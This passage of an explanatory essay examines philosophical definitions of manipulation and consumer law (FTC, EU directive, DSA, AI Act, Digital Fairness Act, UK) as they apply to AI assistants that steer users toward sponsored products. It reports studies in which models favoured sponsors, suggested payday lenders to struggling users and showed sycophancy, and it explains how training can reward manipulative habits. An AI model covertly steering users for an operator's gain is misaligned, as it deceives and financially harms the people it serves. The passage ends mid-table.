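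Philosophers who favour Noggle's approach disagree about whose standards count. In the 1996 version, an influencer manipulates someone only if they are trying to cause what they themselves regard as a fault. The father in Klenk's example sincerely thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty, so by that standard he isn't manipulating her. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which he is manipulating her if her guilt is excessive. The difference matters for commercial assistants because salespeople often come to believe in what they sell. An operator that sincerely but wrongly thinks its own fund is the best would count as manipulating users only under the objective standard.

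Nagging is a problem for both versions, since it can work without giving anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle proposed that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that people who give in to pressure make a different kind of mistake by acting against their own better judgement. An example would be a user who buys travel insurance after an assistant's tenth reminder while still thinking it a waste of money. But a user might also sensibly decide that paying $8 for the insurance is worth it to stop the reminders. That decision doesn't seem to be a mistake, although the reminders still look manipulative.

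### Respect for deliberation

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) called an action manipulative if it does too little to engage people's capacity to think a choice over. Klenk objected that many harmless influences don't engage that capacity at all. A shop assistant's smile, for example, may make a customer more likely to buy without giving them anything to think about.

In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein's latest version defines manipulation as influence that does not respect people's capacity to deliberate. This improves on requiring influence to engage that capacity, because a smile can leave a customer's deliberation alone without disrespecting it. But "respect" is vaguer than "engage", and people who disagree about whether a case is manipulative will probably disagree about whether it shows respect. Sunstein accepts that no single definition covers every kind of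 manipulation.

Under this definition, an assistant can influence people a great deal without manipulating them. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that AI-powered "Choice Engines" could help people overcome missing information and their own biases while preserving their autonomy. An assistant that reminded a user how much a 1% fee costs over thirty years would influence the decision by improving the user's deliberation.

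### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own definition depends on why the influencer chose their method. Someone acts manipulatively if they want another person to do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons that person has to do so. Suppose an operator gives its assistant an enthusiastic tone because enthusiasm sells. If the operator would have used the same tone for a terrible fund, its influence is manipulative.

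On Klenk's account, manipulators don't care whether their methods give people good reasons. Klenk first called this "careless influence" but later, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, preferred "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

The sponsored books are an almost perfect example, because the model would have praised a different book just as warmly had the researchers picked it. Defining manipulation as hidden influence fits this case less well for the readers who noticed the bias.

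Klenk admits that this definition makes many ordinary sales manipulative, since sellers often care only whether a pitch works. But Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. Parents regularly manipulate small children in this sense, often properly. The definition is therefore broader than the everyday accusation of manipulation, and anyone who uses it needs a further argument to show that a particular influence is illegitimate.

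Klenk (2023) argues in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* that indifference also explains why showing people the factors behind an algorithm's output can itself manipulate them. An operator might add "ranked by price and customer reviews" to a list only because tests showed that the line made people buy more. The line could be true even though the operator didn't add it to help people choose.

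### Nudges as reasons

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons, much as explicit advice does. He rejects the view, often held by both critics and defenders of nudges, that nudges bypass reasoning.

One of Levy's examples is an experiment with lung specialists. When they had to decide whether to order a scan for a patient, 54% ordered it. When they learned that a colleague had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers saw this as a bias, because the patient's symptoms were the same in both cases. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs, so it is rational to give it some weight.

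Levy explains the effect of order in a similar way. Candidates at the top of a ballot gain a small advantage, mostly among voters who know little about the election. Those voters may be treating first place as an implied recommendation, as people often do with defaults. The recommendation is worthless here because ballots usually list candidates alphabetically or by lot, but following recommendations is generally a good habit.

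Travellers on Expedia clicked less on hotels that ads had pushed down the page, even though the hotels' rank, and so any advice it implied, hadn't changed. Implied advice therefore can't be the whole explanation of why order matters.

Even where Levy is right, the argument doesn't help an operator that sells first place. If users take the order as advice, a paid order gives them bad advice. Levy accepts that a bad default or a badly chosen frame can undermine autonomy by giving people bad reasons, as a lie does. Replying to a critic in *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) maintains that such dangers are no reason for particular concern about nudges. This is a fair defence of nudging in general, but each nudge must still be judged by whether it gives good reasons.

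Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well when someone nudges them, but warns that a designer can rely on that good reasoning to lead them where the designer wants. A user who sensibly trusts an assistant because it has been right about restaurants and train times is easier to steer towards a bad investment fund than a user who doesn't trust it.

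### The argument from unavoidable ordering

A list has to have some order. Defenders of nudges use facts like this to argue that deliberately choosing one arrangement can't be manipulative, since some arrangement would have influenced people anyway. By that argument, an assistant that must put one fund first isn't manipulating users if it picks the fund that pays for the placement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. Jones deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable hardly excuses Jones for bumping the rival on purpose.

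The story shows that a deliberate use of influence can be wrong even when that kind of influence is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that deliberate ordering is wrong. A passenger who braces against a pole to avoid falling on a child is also controlling the bumping, and nobody would complain. An assistant that puts the cheapest of several identical funds first is more like this passenger, while one that sells the top spot is more like Jones. The fact that every list has an order therefore rules out only the objection that influencing people through order is always wrong.

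### Four cases

The accounts are easier to compare on specific cases. Suppose a user asks an assistant about index funds, and the assistant does one of the following:

- It lists all the funds from A to Z, so that the user can find them easily.
- It orders the list by the commission each fund pays the operator, without disclosing this.
- It labels one fund "our pick" and discloses that the operator earns a commission on it. The fund really is the best one for the user.
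- It truthfully describes one fund's long record and large size, but leaves out that the fund charges three times as much as a rival tracking the same index.

The philosophers don't discuss these exact cases, so the verdicts below come from applying their definitions.

| Case | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk | Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical list | No | No | No | No |
| Undisclosed commission order | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
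| Disclosed pick that is the best option | No | No | Depends on the motive | No |
| True but one-sided description | If the user can't easily detect it | Yes | Depends on the motive | Yes |

The alphabetical list is not manipulative under any of the four definitions, even though it gives some funds an advantage, because nobody is using the order to get the user to buy a particular fund. Renaming an expensive fund so that it comes first is different, because it is a deliberate, mostly hidden way to gain attention and would work equally well for a terrible fund.

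Ranking funds by undisclosed commission is the clearest case of manipulation. It is in doubt only on Noggle's account, and only when the funds that pay the most commission are also the best. The user then attends to the right funds and correctly believes that the top one is good, although one could reply that the user still has a false belief about why it is at the top. The ranking is still manipulative for Susser and colleagues, because the influence is hidden, and for Klenk, because the operator would have used the same order even if the funds had been bad.

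Klenk's definition differs from the others on the disclosed pick. The user knows that the assistant is making a recommendation and that the operator earns money from it, and the recommendation is correct. Nothing is hidden, and there is no mistake or obvious lack of respect. But if the operator would have put the same label on whichever fund paid it the most, the pick is still manipulative under Klenk's definition. That seems harsh when the user got good advice and knew about the payment, but it identifies a real risk, because the operator's next user may get bad advice.

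The one-sided description causes the most disagreement. It is manipulative on Noggle's account because it draws attention away from the fee, which matters more than the fund's size. It also does poorly on Sunstein's account, since leaving out the decisive fact hardly respects the user's deliberation. A Guardian essay proposing a right not to be manipulated lists showing only the attractive side of a deal as a typical technique, but it would limit a legal right to the most egregious trickery.

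For Susser and colleagues, whether an influence is manipulative depends on what the user can easily find out. People reading a fund company's brochure expect it to leave out the drawbacks and know to look elsewhere. Someone who thinks of an assistant as a neutral adviser has much less reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Klenk's definition gives an odd result here. A long record is arguably a reason to buy a fund, so an operator that mentions it for that reason isn't indifferent to reasons, and the definition doesn't count its description as manipulative even if it hides a much stronger reason not to buy. If the operator mentions the record only because doing so increases sales, the same description is manipulative. But the user is equally misled in both cases, which suggests that the definition should also cover indifference to reasons against a choice.

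### Does manipulation need intent?

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires an intention to influence, and Noggle's 1996 definition requires an attempt. Neither definition fits easily when a model learns to steer people without anyone planning it. The coding models that favoured their own makers' cloud services may be an example, since nobody has shown that the companies wanted this.

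*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a language model can become manipulative. It may learn manipulative habits by imitating novels and web pages. Training can also reward such habits. Developers often train models to produce answers that human raters approve of, and raters may approve of a wrong answer because it sounds authoritative. The model then learns to sound authoritative, although the developers only wanted good answers.

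"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" analyses manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can find such incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a shopping assistant's reward depends on sales, one path runs from its description of a product to the user's opinion, then to a purchase and the reward, so the assistant has an incentive to change the user's opinion. A program that orders maths exercises to help students learn also has an incentive to change what they believe, and it would be useless if it didn't, so an incentive alone can't be enough for manipulation.

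Carroll and colleagues define intent without assuming that the system has a mind. Under their definition, a system intends to do something if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Without this condition, a definition of manipulation might include a single harmful sentence that a model produced at random during training. But applying the condition requires measuring planning inside a system, and researchers don't agree on how to do that.

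One approach is to check whether a system changes its behaviour when its actions have different effects. The models Wu and colleagues tested would give a mixed result. They favoured sponsors, which left travellers with the expensive flight, but most models barely responded to the size of the commission, so they don't look like systems planning to maximise the operator's revenue.

Carroll and colleagues agree with Susser that manipulation must be covert. In their view, an influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. This handles guilt trips badly, because it would count the daughter as coerced even though she could still have gone to New York. It is also unclear what a person must be unaware of for an influence to be covert. Readers who saw a "Sponsored" label knew which book the assistant was promoting, but not that its faint praise for the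 other four was part of the promotion.

Harm is difficult to judge because it depends on a comparison. Under a common definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it, but an assistant's answer could be compared with an alphabetical list, a rival assistant's answer or no help at all. An independent adviser's ranking is probably the fairest comparison for someone who asked for advice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how well they work, which is sensible because a technique that fails on one user may succeed on another.

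Later writers have mostly tried to keep what is useful about intent as a criterion without requiring that anyone meant to manipulate. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) keeps Carroll and colleagues' version of intent because it separates systematic patterns from chance, but warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness. Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that accounts based on trickery can't readily classify unintended manipulation, and that this kind may turn out to be the greater risk.

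Dropping intent completely causes a different problem, because accidental influence can then count as manipulation. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives the example of Daniel, who suddenly wants to get drunk and relive the excitement of an old relationship after another person happens to set off that desire. The influence bypasses Daniel's reasoning, but that person hasn't manipulated him. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, Klenk suggests focusing on non-accidental influence, whether or not anybody intended it. That seems about right for assistants. Unlike the chance influence on Daniel, a model's recommendation of the sponsored flight in 80 out of 100 conversations is a result that its training or instructions have made likely.

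An operator may be responsible for manipulation it did not set out to cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a person can manipulate through recklessness, by trying to get their way without caring how. It also raises the possibility that an algorithm is manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent this. That description could cover an operator that has never checked whether its assistant steers users. If the operator does find steering and leaves it in place, it can no longer call the steering unintended.

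### Shared features and remaining disputes

Most of these accounts, even those that don't treat secrecy as essential, give weight to whether users can see what is influencing them. Recent work on AI still relies heavily on this criterion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covert steering towards a hidden objective. Most accounts also consider whether the influence helps people respond to good reasons, and whether it exploits a weakness such as haste or misplaced trust.

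According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen regards manipulation as a matter of degree that depends only on features like these, with no single feature that every case must have. On this view, a secretly paid ranking would be a clear case because it has several of them, and a one-sided description would be a less clear one. This account fits the four cases well, but it gives an operator no definite point at which to stop.

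Philosophers still disagree about whether manipulation can be fully open, whose standards determine what counts as a good reason, how much intent manipulation requires, and whether it is wrong in itself. Few think it is always wrong, since tricking a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden seems justified, but few think it is wrong only when it harms someone. Cohen argues that it isn't even typically bad, because people use it every day to smooth over awkward moments. Sophie Gibert argues that it is wrong only when it violates some other right. On that view, a secretly paid ranking might be wrong because the operator had promised impartial advice.

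An operator can act on much of this without settling the definition of manipulation. Another philosopher, Anne Barnhill, suggests that in practical ethics it often matters more to identify the specific feature people object to and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. In the list ordered by commission, payment determines the order without the user's knowledge. Hardly anyone asking for advice would agree to that, whether or not they considered it manipulation.

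## Consumer law on paid rankings and dark patterns

An operator that secretly ranks a list by commission can break American consumer law even if no one would call the list manipulative. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, bans unfair or deceptive practices in most kinds of business. It applies to many products that the brokerage rules don't cover, such as laptops and hotel rooms.

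### What counts as deception

The FTC's 1983 policy statement sets out a three-part test for deception. A company must say, omit or do something that is likely to mislead. The FTC judges this from the perspective of consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. The statement, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone paid too much. It also presumes that express claims are material, since companies rarely advertise things that buyers don't care about.

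Suppose a comparison site publishes "The best savings accounts, ranked by our experts" but orders the accounts by how much each bank pays the site. The heading is a representation that the order reflects quality. A reasonable reader would believe it, and many readers will choose an account because it is near the top, so all three elements are present. The heading "Our partners, ordered by how much they pay us" would not be misleading.

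A ranking with no heading is a harder case, because the FTC has to show that the lack of disclosure misleads people. In 2013 letters to search engine companies, the FTC wrote that people ordinarily expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, so paid results should be easy to tell apart from the rest. The letters also covered voice search. If someone asks a phone for an Italian restaurant and hears a paid result, the disclosure should be audible too. An assistant that answers in its own words is similar to voice search, and its users have at least as much reason to assume that no one paid for the answer.

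### LendEDU and Trivago

The FTC applied the test to a paid ranking in 2020. LendEDU ran a website that compared student loans, personal loans and credit cards, and it described its information as "objective", "accurate" and "unbiased". The FTC's complaint alleged that LendEDU sold positions in its rankings and gave higher places and better ratings to companies that paid more. The FTC also alleged that 111 of LendEDU's 126 reviews on the review site Trustpilot came from employees, their friends and families, or other associates. LendEDU settled for $350,000.

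The complaint did not depend on the top loans being bad, because even a borrower who found the best loan on the market ranked first had relied on LendEDU's false claim about how it got there. Deception law can therefore cover a travel assistant that sells first place to an airline, even if that airline has the best flight. But LendEDU's promises were unusually explicit, and because it settled, no court decided whether vaguer ones would also have been deceptive.

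Trivago's ranking was subtler because no booking site had bought first place outright. Payment was one factor in a score, as it is in any ranking that adds the operator's gain to the user's. Trivago, a hotel comparison site, told Australians that it would help them find cheap rooms, and for each hotel it displayed one booking site's offer more prominently than the others. Its algorithm gave a lot of weight to how much each booking site paid per click. In 66.8% of listings, the prominent offer was more expensive than another offer for the same hotel. Australia's Federal Court found that Trivago had misled consumers, and in 2022 it imposed a penalty of A$44.7 million.

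### Europe's ban on undisclosed paid ranking

In the European Union, a regulator often doesn't have to establish what people expected. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 contains a general ban on misleading and aggressive practices, plus a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. An amendment that has applied since May 2022 added undisclosed paid ranking to the blacklist. Traders that show search results must clearly disclose any advertisement and any payment made specifically to rank a product higher.

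Payment for a higher ranking can be indirect. If a hotel moves up the list by agreeing to a higher commission on each booking, the site has to disclose that. A listing fee that every hotel pays, and that buys no advantage, doesn't count as payment for ranking.

The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology it uses to present them. This definition fits assistants quite well. If an assistant describes one flight in four sentences and its rivals in one each, that flight is more prominent even without a numbered list. It is less certain whether a chat reply contains "search results". When a user asks for flights to Mumbai and the assistant looks them up, the flights it lists are hard to call anything else. If a model names five brands of drill from memory, an operator could argue that they are not search results.

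The same amendment requires websites that let consumers search among different sellers to state the main parameters behind the ranking and their relative importance. It exempts online search engines, which have a similar duty under a separate 2019 regulation. The requirement works well for a site that sorts hotels by price, distance and rating, but is harder to apply to a language model, whose tendency to recommend DeWalt drills comes from its training rather than a list of weighted factors. An operator could truthfully say that price and availability matter, but it may not know how much.

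The ban covers only payments, so it does not require an operator to disclose that it puts its own product first. The general rules on misleading practices could still apply, particularly if the operator has claimed to be neutral.

### The FTC's proposal on steering by AI

On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on how deception law applies when a company alters what its AI system tells people. An executive order had directed the agency to address changes that developers make because of state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

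The FTC's argument follows the 1983 test. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the FTC starts from years of marketing in which AI companies have said or implied that their products give the best answer they can. The FTC quotes some of this marketing as evidence. If a company then steers its model away from a correct answer without telling users, it may have deceived them. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that a company may be able to avoid deceiving users by being truthful about its model's objectives.

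The FTC illustrates this theory with a company that steers its model to comply with Colorado's AI law, which began as a law against algorithmic discrimination. In the FTC's view, obeying a state law is no defence if the steering deceives users. A secretly sponsored answer would also fit the theory well.

That example explains much of the opposition. Writing for the digital rights group EFF, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and that the FTC should focus on protecting consumers. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) bases a free-speech objection on two Supreme Court decisions, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which protected video games as speech, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treated a platform's selection of posts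 as expression. It also objects that the FTC has not identified any deceived consumers.

The free-speech objection is strong when people disagree about what the accurate answer is. An official would have to decide what the truth is about a contested question in history or politics before deciding whether a model had "suppressed" it. But the FTC can judge a paid ranking of flights without knowing which flight is best, because it only has to determine whether money affected the order and whether the company led people to think otherwise. American courts also give misleading commercial speech no constitutional protection.

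The FTC can act against claims that are likely to mislead, so it doesn't strictly need to show that anyone was misled. It does need to show what reasonable users would believe, and a slogan such as "your most helpful assistant" is probably too vague to be much evidence of that. But OpenAI has specifically told the public that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If that turned out to be false, the FTC could bring a case much like the one against LendEDU without any new policy.

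The statement is still a proposal. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in the Federal Register set a 31 July deadline for comments, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) records nothing after the consultation closed. A final version would show companies how the FTC interprets the existing statute but would not bind the courts.

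### Dark patterns in the United States

A company can make a choice difficult without saying anything false. For example, someone who has to click through six accurate screens to cancel a subscription may give up before finishing. In such cases, the FTC can use Section 5's ban on unfair practices, which doesn't require deception. It has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

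Unfairness is a more demanding test than deception. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, dissented two years ago when the agency penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that other people's possible misuse of a tool was not enough. That objection would be much weaker against an operator that steers its own users. Zweifel-Keegan argues more broadly that companies are liable under consumer law for what their AI agents do.

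The FTC's 2022 report *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* sorted dark patterns into four groups: designs that mislead people or disguise advertising, make it hard to cancel, bury important terms and fees, or trick people into sharing data. The first group includes comparison sites that claim to be neutral but rank companies by how much they pay. The FTC can therefore treat such a ranking as a dark pattern and still pursue it as ordinary deception.

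The largest case concerned Amazon Prime. The FTC sued in June 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled people without their clear consent and had deliberately made it hard to cancel. Cancelling online took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, in a process Amazon called "Iliad". Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion ($1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds) without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime. The case was easier than one about steering would be, because the FTC could rely on a statute about online subscriptions as well as Section 5.

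Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million over a confusing button layout. Players could buy something by accident while trying to wake the game from sleep mode.

A much smaller case is a better precedent for assistants because it was about wording. Credit Karma told people that they were "pre-approved" for credit cards, but almost a third of those who applied were refused. According to the FTC, the company had tested the phrase against "excellent odds" and knew that "pre-approved" got more clicks. In 2022, it agreed to pay $3 million. An assistant could easily make the same mistake in a friendly sentence about a user's chances of approval. Credit Karma belongs to Intuit, OpenAI's partner for credit cards in ChatGPT.

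### California's definition

California's privacy statute defines a dark pattern as a user interface designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Under the accompanying regulations, the company's intent is a factor but is not decisive. An interface may still be a dark pattern if the company did not intend this effect but knows about it and does not fix it. Deliberate ignorance of the effect can also count against the company.

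The regulations come close to the view that someone can manipulate people through recklessness. They would suit a model that learned to steer users during training, since the operator could not defend itself by showing that nobody had planned the steering.

However, the definition covers only privacy choices. A business that gets someone's agreement through a dark pattern does not have valid consent to use their data. In 2025 California's privacy regulator fined Honda $632,500, partly because its website required two steps to refuse tracking but only one to accept it. If an assistant nags a user to link a bank account, its operator could also lack valid consent. The definition would not cover an assistant that talks a user into an expensive flight, though other laws might.

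A regulator has to show that the design impaired people's choices, and a "substantial effect" on those choices isn't enough to show that. The sales pitches in the sponsored-book experiment certainly had a substantial effect. But a clear warning that a fund charges triple the normal fee might change just as many choices, and it would improve people's decisions.

### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

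The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates companies that carry, host or help people find other people's content. Under Article 25, online platforms may not design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Act doesn't define "manipulate", but a court could avoid most of the philosophers' disputes about the word by relying on the "materially impairs" clause, which mentions neither intent nor secrecy.

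The European Commission put ChatGPT in the DSA's category of very large online search engines on 31 August 2026, and designated Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large online platforms, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Under the DSA, an online platform stores information that its users provide and spreads it to the public. The threshold for both categories is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

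Article 25 therefore doesn't appear to bind ChatGPT. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) also treats it as applying only to online platforms. Article 25 might conceivably apply to OpenAI for some part of the service that publishes what users create, but designation as a search engine doesn't make it apply.

If ChatGPT is not a platform, consumers lose less protection than it might seem, because Article 25 of the Digital Services Act excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. That directive applies to any trader dealing with consumers, so a complaint about paid product recommendations would mostly fall under it even if ChatGPT were a platform.

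The designation also requires OpenAI to assess at least once a year whether ChatGPT creates systemic risks, including risks to consumer protection, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check its compliance. OpenAI must also keep a public archive of the ads it shows, including who paid for each one. Researchers could use the archive to check whether advertisers appear in ChatGPT's answers more often than similar companies that don't advertise, though a difference might only mean that popular companies advertise more.

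PPC Land puts the compliance deadline at the end of December 2026, while Slaughter and May puts it in January 2027. Nobody yet knows exactly how the Commission will apply the rules to a chatbot. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the answers to emerge only through the Commission's supervision over the coming months.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

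Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are met. The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, it must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

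The ban covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody has to intend the manipulation. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can fall under the ban even if its provider did not mean it to manipulate anyone, for example if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data.

The bigger obstacle to applying the ban is the requirement of significant harm. Under the guidelines, harm can be financial or psychological as well as physical, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A traveller who pays $40 too much for a flight has clearly not suffered significant harm, but a retired person who moves most of their savings into an unsuitable product may well have. An assistant that costs a million travellers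 $40 each is a less clear case. The ban mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could try adding up the losses, but ordinary commercial steering looks like an unpromising test case. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are also not harmful manipulation in themselves.

A related ban may be more useful. It prohibits AI systems from exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but also applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, most models suggested a sponsored payday lender to users who were short of money. An operator that set up its assistant to do this would struggle to argue that the users' situation was irrelevant, and very expensive loans can do lasting damage.

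### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would close several of these gaps. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The directive predates the "data and attention economy", according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). As of December 2026 the proposal is not binding. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the final law enters into force.

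Article 10 of the proposal uses the language of the DSA's Article 25 without its main limitation. It would apply to every trader with an online interface, so it would cover an assistant's operator even if that operator were a search engine. For certain infringements that affect consumers across the EU, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

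The proposal also adds dark patterns to the blacklist. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts ten of them among 62 banned practices. They include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and making it seem that a highlighted option is the only one available. The Commission could add more digital patterns without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power and think it should extend to the whole blacklist, so the Commission could also update the rules on offline practices.

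Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for a consumer. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), people using such an agent for the first time would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only certain purchases based on criteria they set, such as a maximum price, or none at all. If the company behind the agent earns money by suggesting a purchase or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and wait for approval, even if the consumer had chosen to confirm nothing.

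The travel assistant that earns $80 for selling the $640 flight would have to tell the user about the commission and get approval for the purchase, even if the user had told it to book without asking. It could book the $600 flight, which earns the operator nothing, without this step. Taking commissions would therefore make an operator's service less convenient, which gives it an incentive not to take them. Dolejš says the disclosure is meant to prevent AI agents from becoming "double agents".

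The conflict-of-interest wording also covers more than the existing ban on undisclosed payments. A retailer's agent that favours the retailer's own brand presumably has a conflict even though nobody has paid for the recommendation.

Article 26 may have limited effect. Labels do little to reduce a persuasive assistant's influence, and a confirmation request is partly a label. It does make people stop, but users who see the same request with every purchase may soon approve it without reading. The article also excludes financial services, so it would not cover an agent that bought index funds. It applies only to systems that can enter into contracts, so an assistant that only recommends laptops would instead come under Article 10 and the general rules. Assistants still influence far more purchases through recommendations than they make themselves.

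Some proposals go further. DSA Observatory (2026) argued before the Act appeared that EU law should define commercial practices to include all the influences, designs and interactions that people encounter online. That would remove any doubt about whether a chat reply counts as a commercial practice, but regulators would still have to decide which influences are unfair. Freshfields describes another suggestion, that digital assistants disclose their selection criteria upfront.

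### The British position

Britain regulates assistants through general consumer law, with no special rule for them. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive practices, and since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to enforce these bans without going to court first. Mondaq's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* notes that the CMA has published guidance on AI agents and that businesses whose agents break the rules risk fines of up to 10% of global turnover.

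Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers* summarises the legal position as "no change in principle". The concerns it lists include highly personalised agents that steer people in ways they don't fully understand. CMS's *AI shopping agents*, however, suggests that the present law may need updating sooner than expected.

In 2019 the CMA obtained commitments from Expedia, Booking.com and other hotel sites to tell people when commission affected the order of their results. The same reasoning could easily apply to an assistant that recommends hotels.

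### Interface rules and generated text

Most dark-pattern cases have been about buttons, boxes and sequences of screens, and a conversation may have none of these. The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, so a chat window is one. It is less clear that each reply is part of how the operator designs or operates the interface, rather than content that appears in it. Treating a reply as part of the design or operation seems right when the operator has shaped it through hidden instructions, because the operator is then using the reply to influence users' choices, as a website operator might use a button.

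Some dark patterns carry over easily from websites to AI assistants. A shop might label its refusal button "No thanks, I'd rather pay full price", and an assistant can ask whether the user really wants to throw away the saving. An assistant can also falsely claim that only two seats are left. Judging whether an assistant has made one option seem like the only one is harder. An assistant that names a single fund hasn't greyed out the others, and the user can ask for more. Whether the reply gives the impression that there is no alternative depends on the question and on how much the user already knows.

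Other techniques have no visual counterpart, and researchers have started cataloguing them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, published a taxonomy of chatbot dark patterns in May 2026. An earlier benchmark, DarkBench (2025), uses 660 prompts to test language models for six patterns: favouring the developer's products, encouraging users to keep talking, agreeing with them too readily, presenting itself as human-like, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text the model has agreed only to rewrite. Several of these would rarely break consumer law by themselves. A user could not sue a chatbot's maker for deception because the chatbot overpraised a poem, but the same flattery just before a sales pitch might form part of a case.

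Selective elicitation best illustrates the difficulty. An assistant can ask a user about comfort, never mention sound quality, and then recommend the more comfortable headphones without saying anything false. A regulator could argue that the recommendation implies the assistant asked about everything that mattered, so leaving out the question about sound quality was a misleading omission. This is a reasonable reading of both American and European law, but the claim would be hard to prove because an assistant may skip the same question just to be brief.

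Evidence of steering is harder to collect from an AI assistant than from an ordinary website. Amazon's cancellation process took the same six clicks for everybody, so one investigator with a screen recorder could document it. An assistant may steer some users and not others, and its operator can produce many genuine transcripts that show no steering. Laws based on effects are easier to apply here than laws that require proof of purpose, because repeated tests can measure an effect. The FTC can also demand internal documents. Credit Karma's own tests of the term "pre-approved" helped show what the company knew, and an operator that tests which tone of voice sells more will leave similar records.

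Remedies also need to change somewhat. A regulator can order a company to add a decline button, but it would struggle to write an order requiring an even-handed tone. It would do better to order the operator to keep payments out of the ranking and out of the model's instructions.

The rules differ widely in how much harm they require, as the table shows.

| Rule | Trigger | Role of intent | Harm required | Whom it binds |
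|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC deception rule | Claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point | Not required | None beyond a likely effect on decisions | Most businesses in the US, but not banks |
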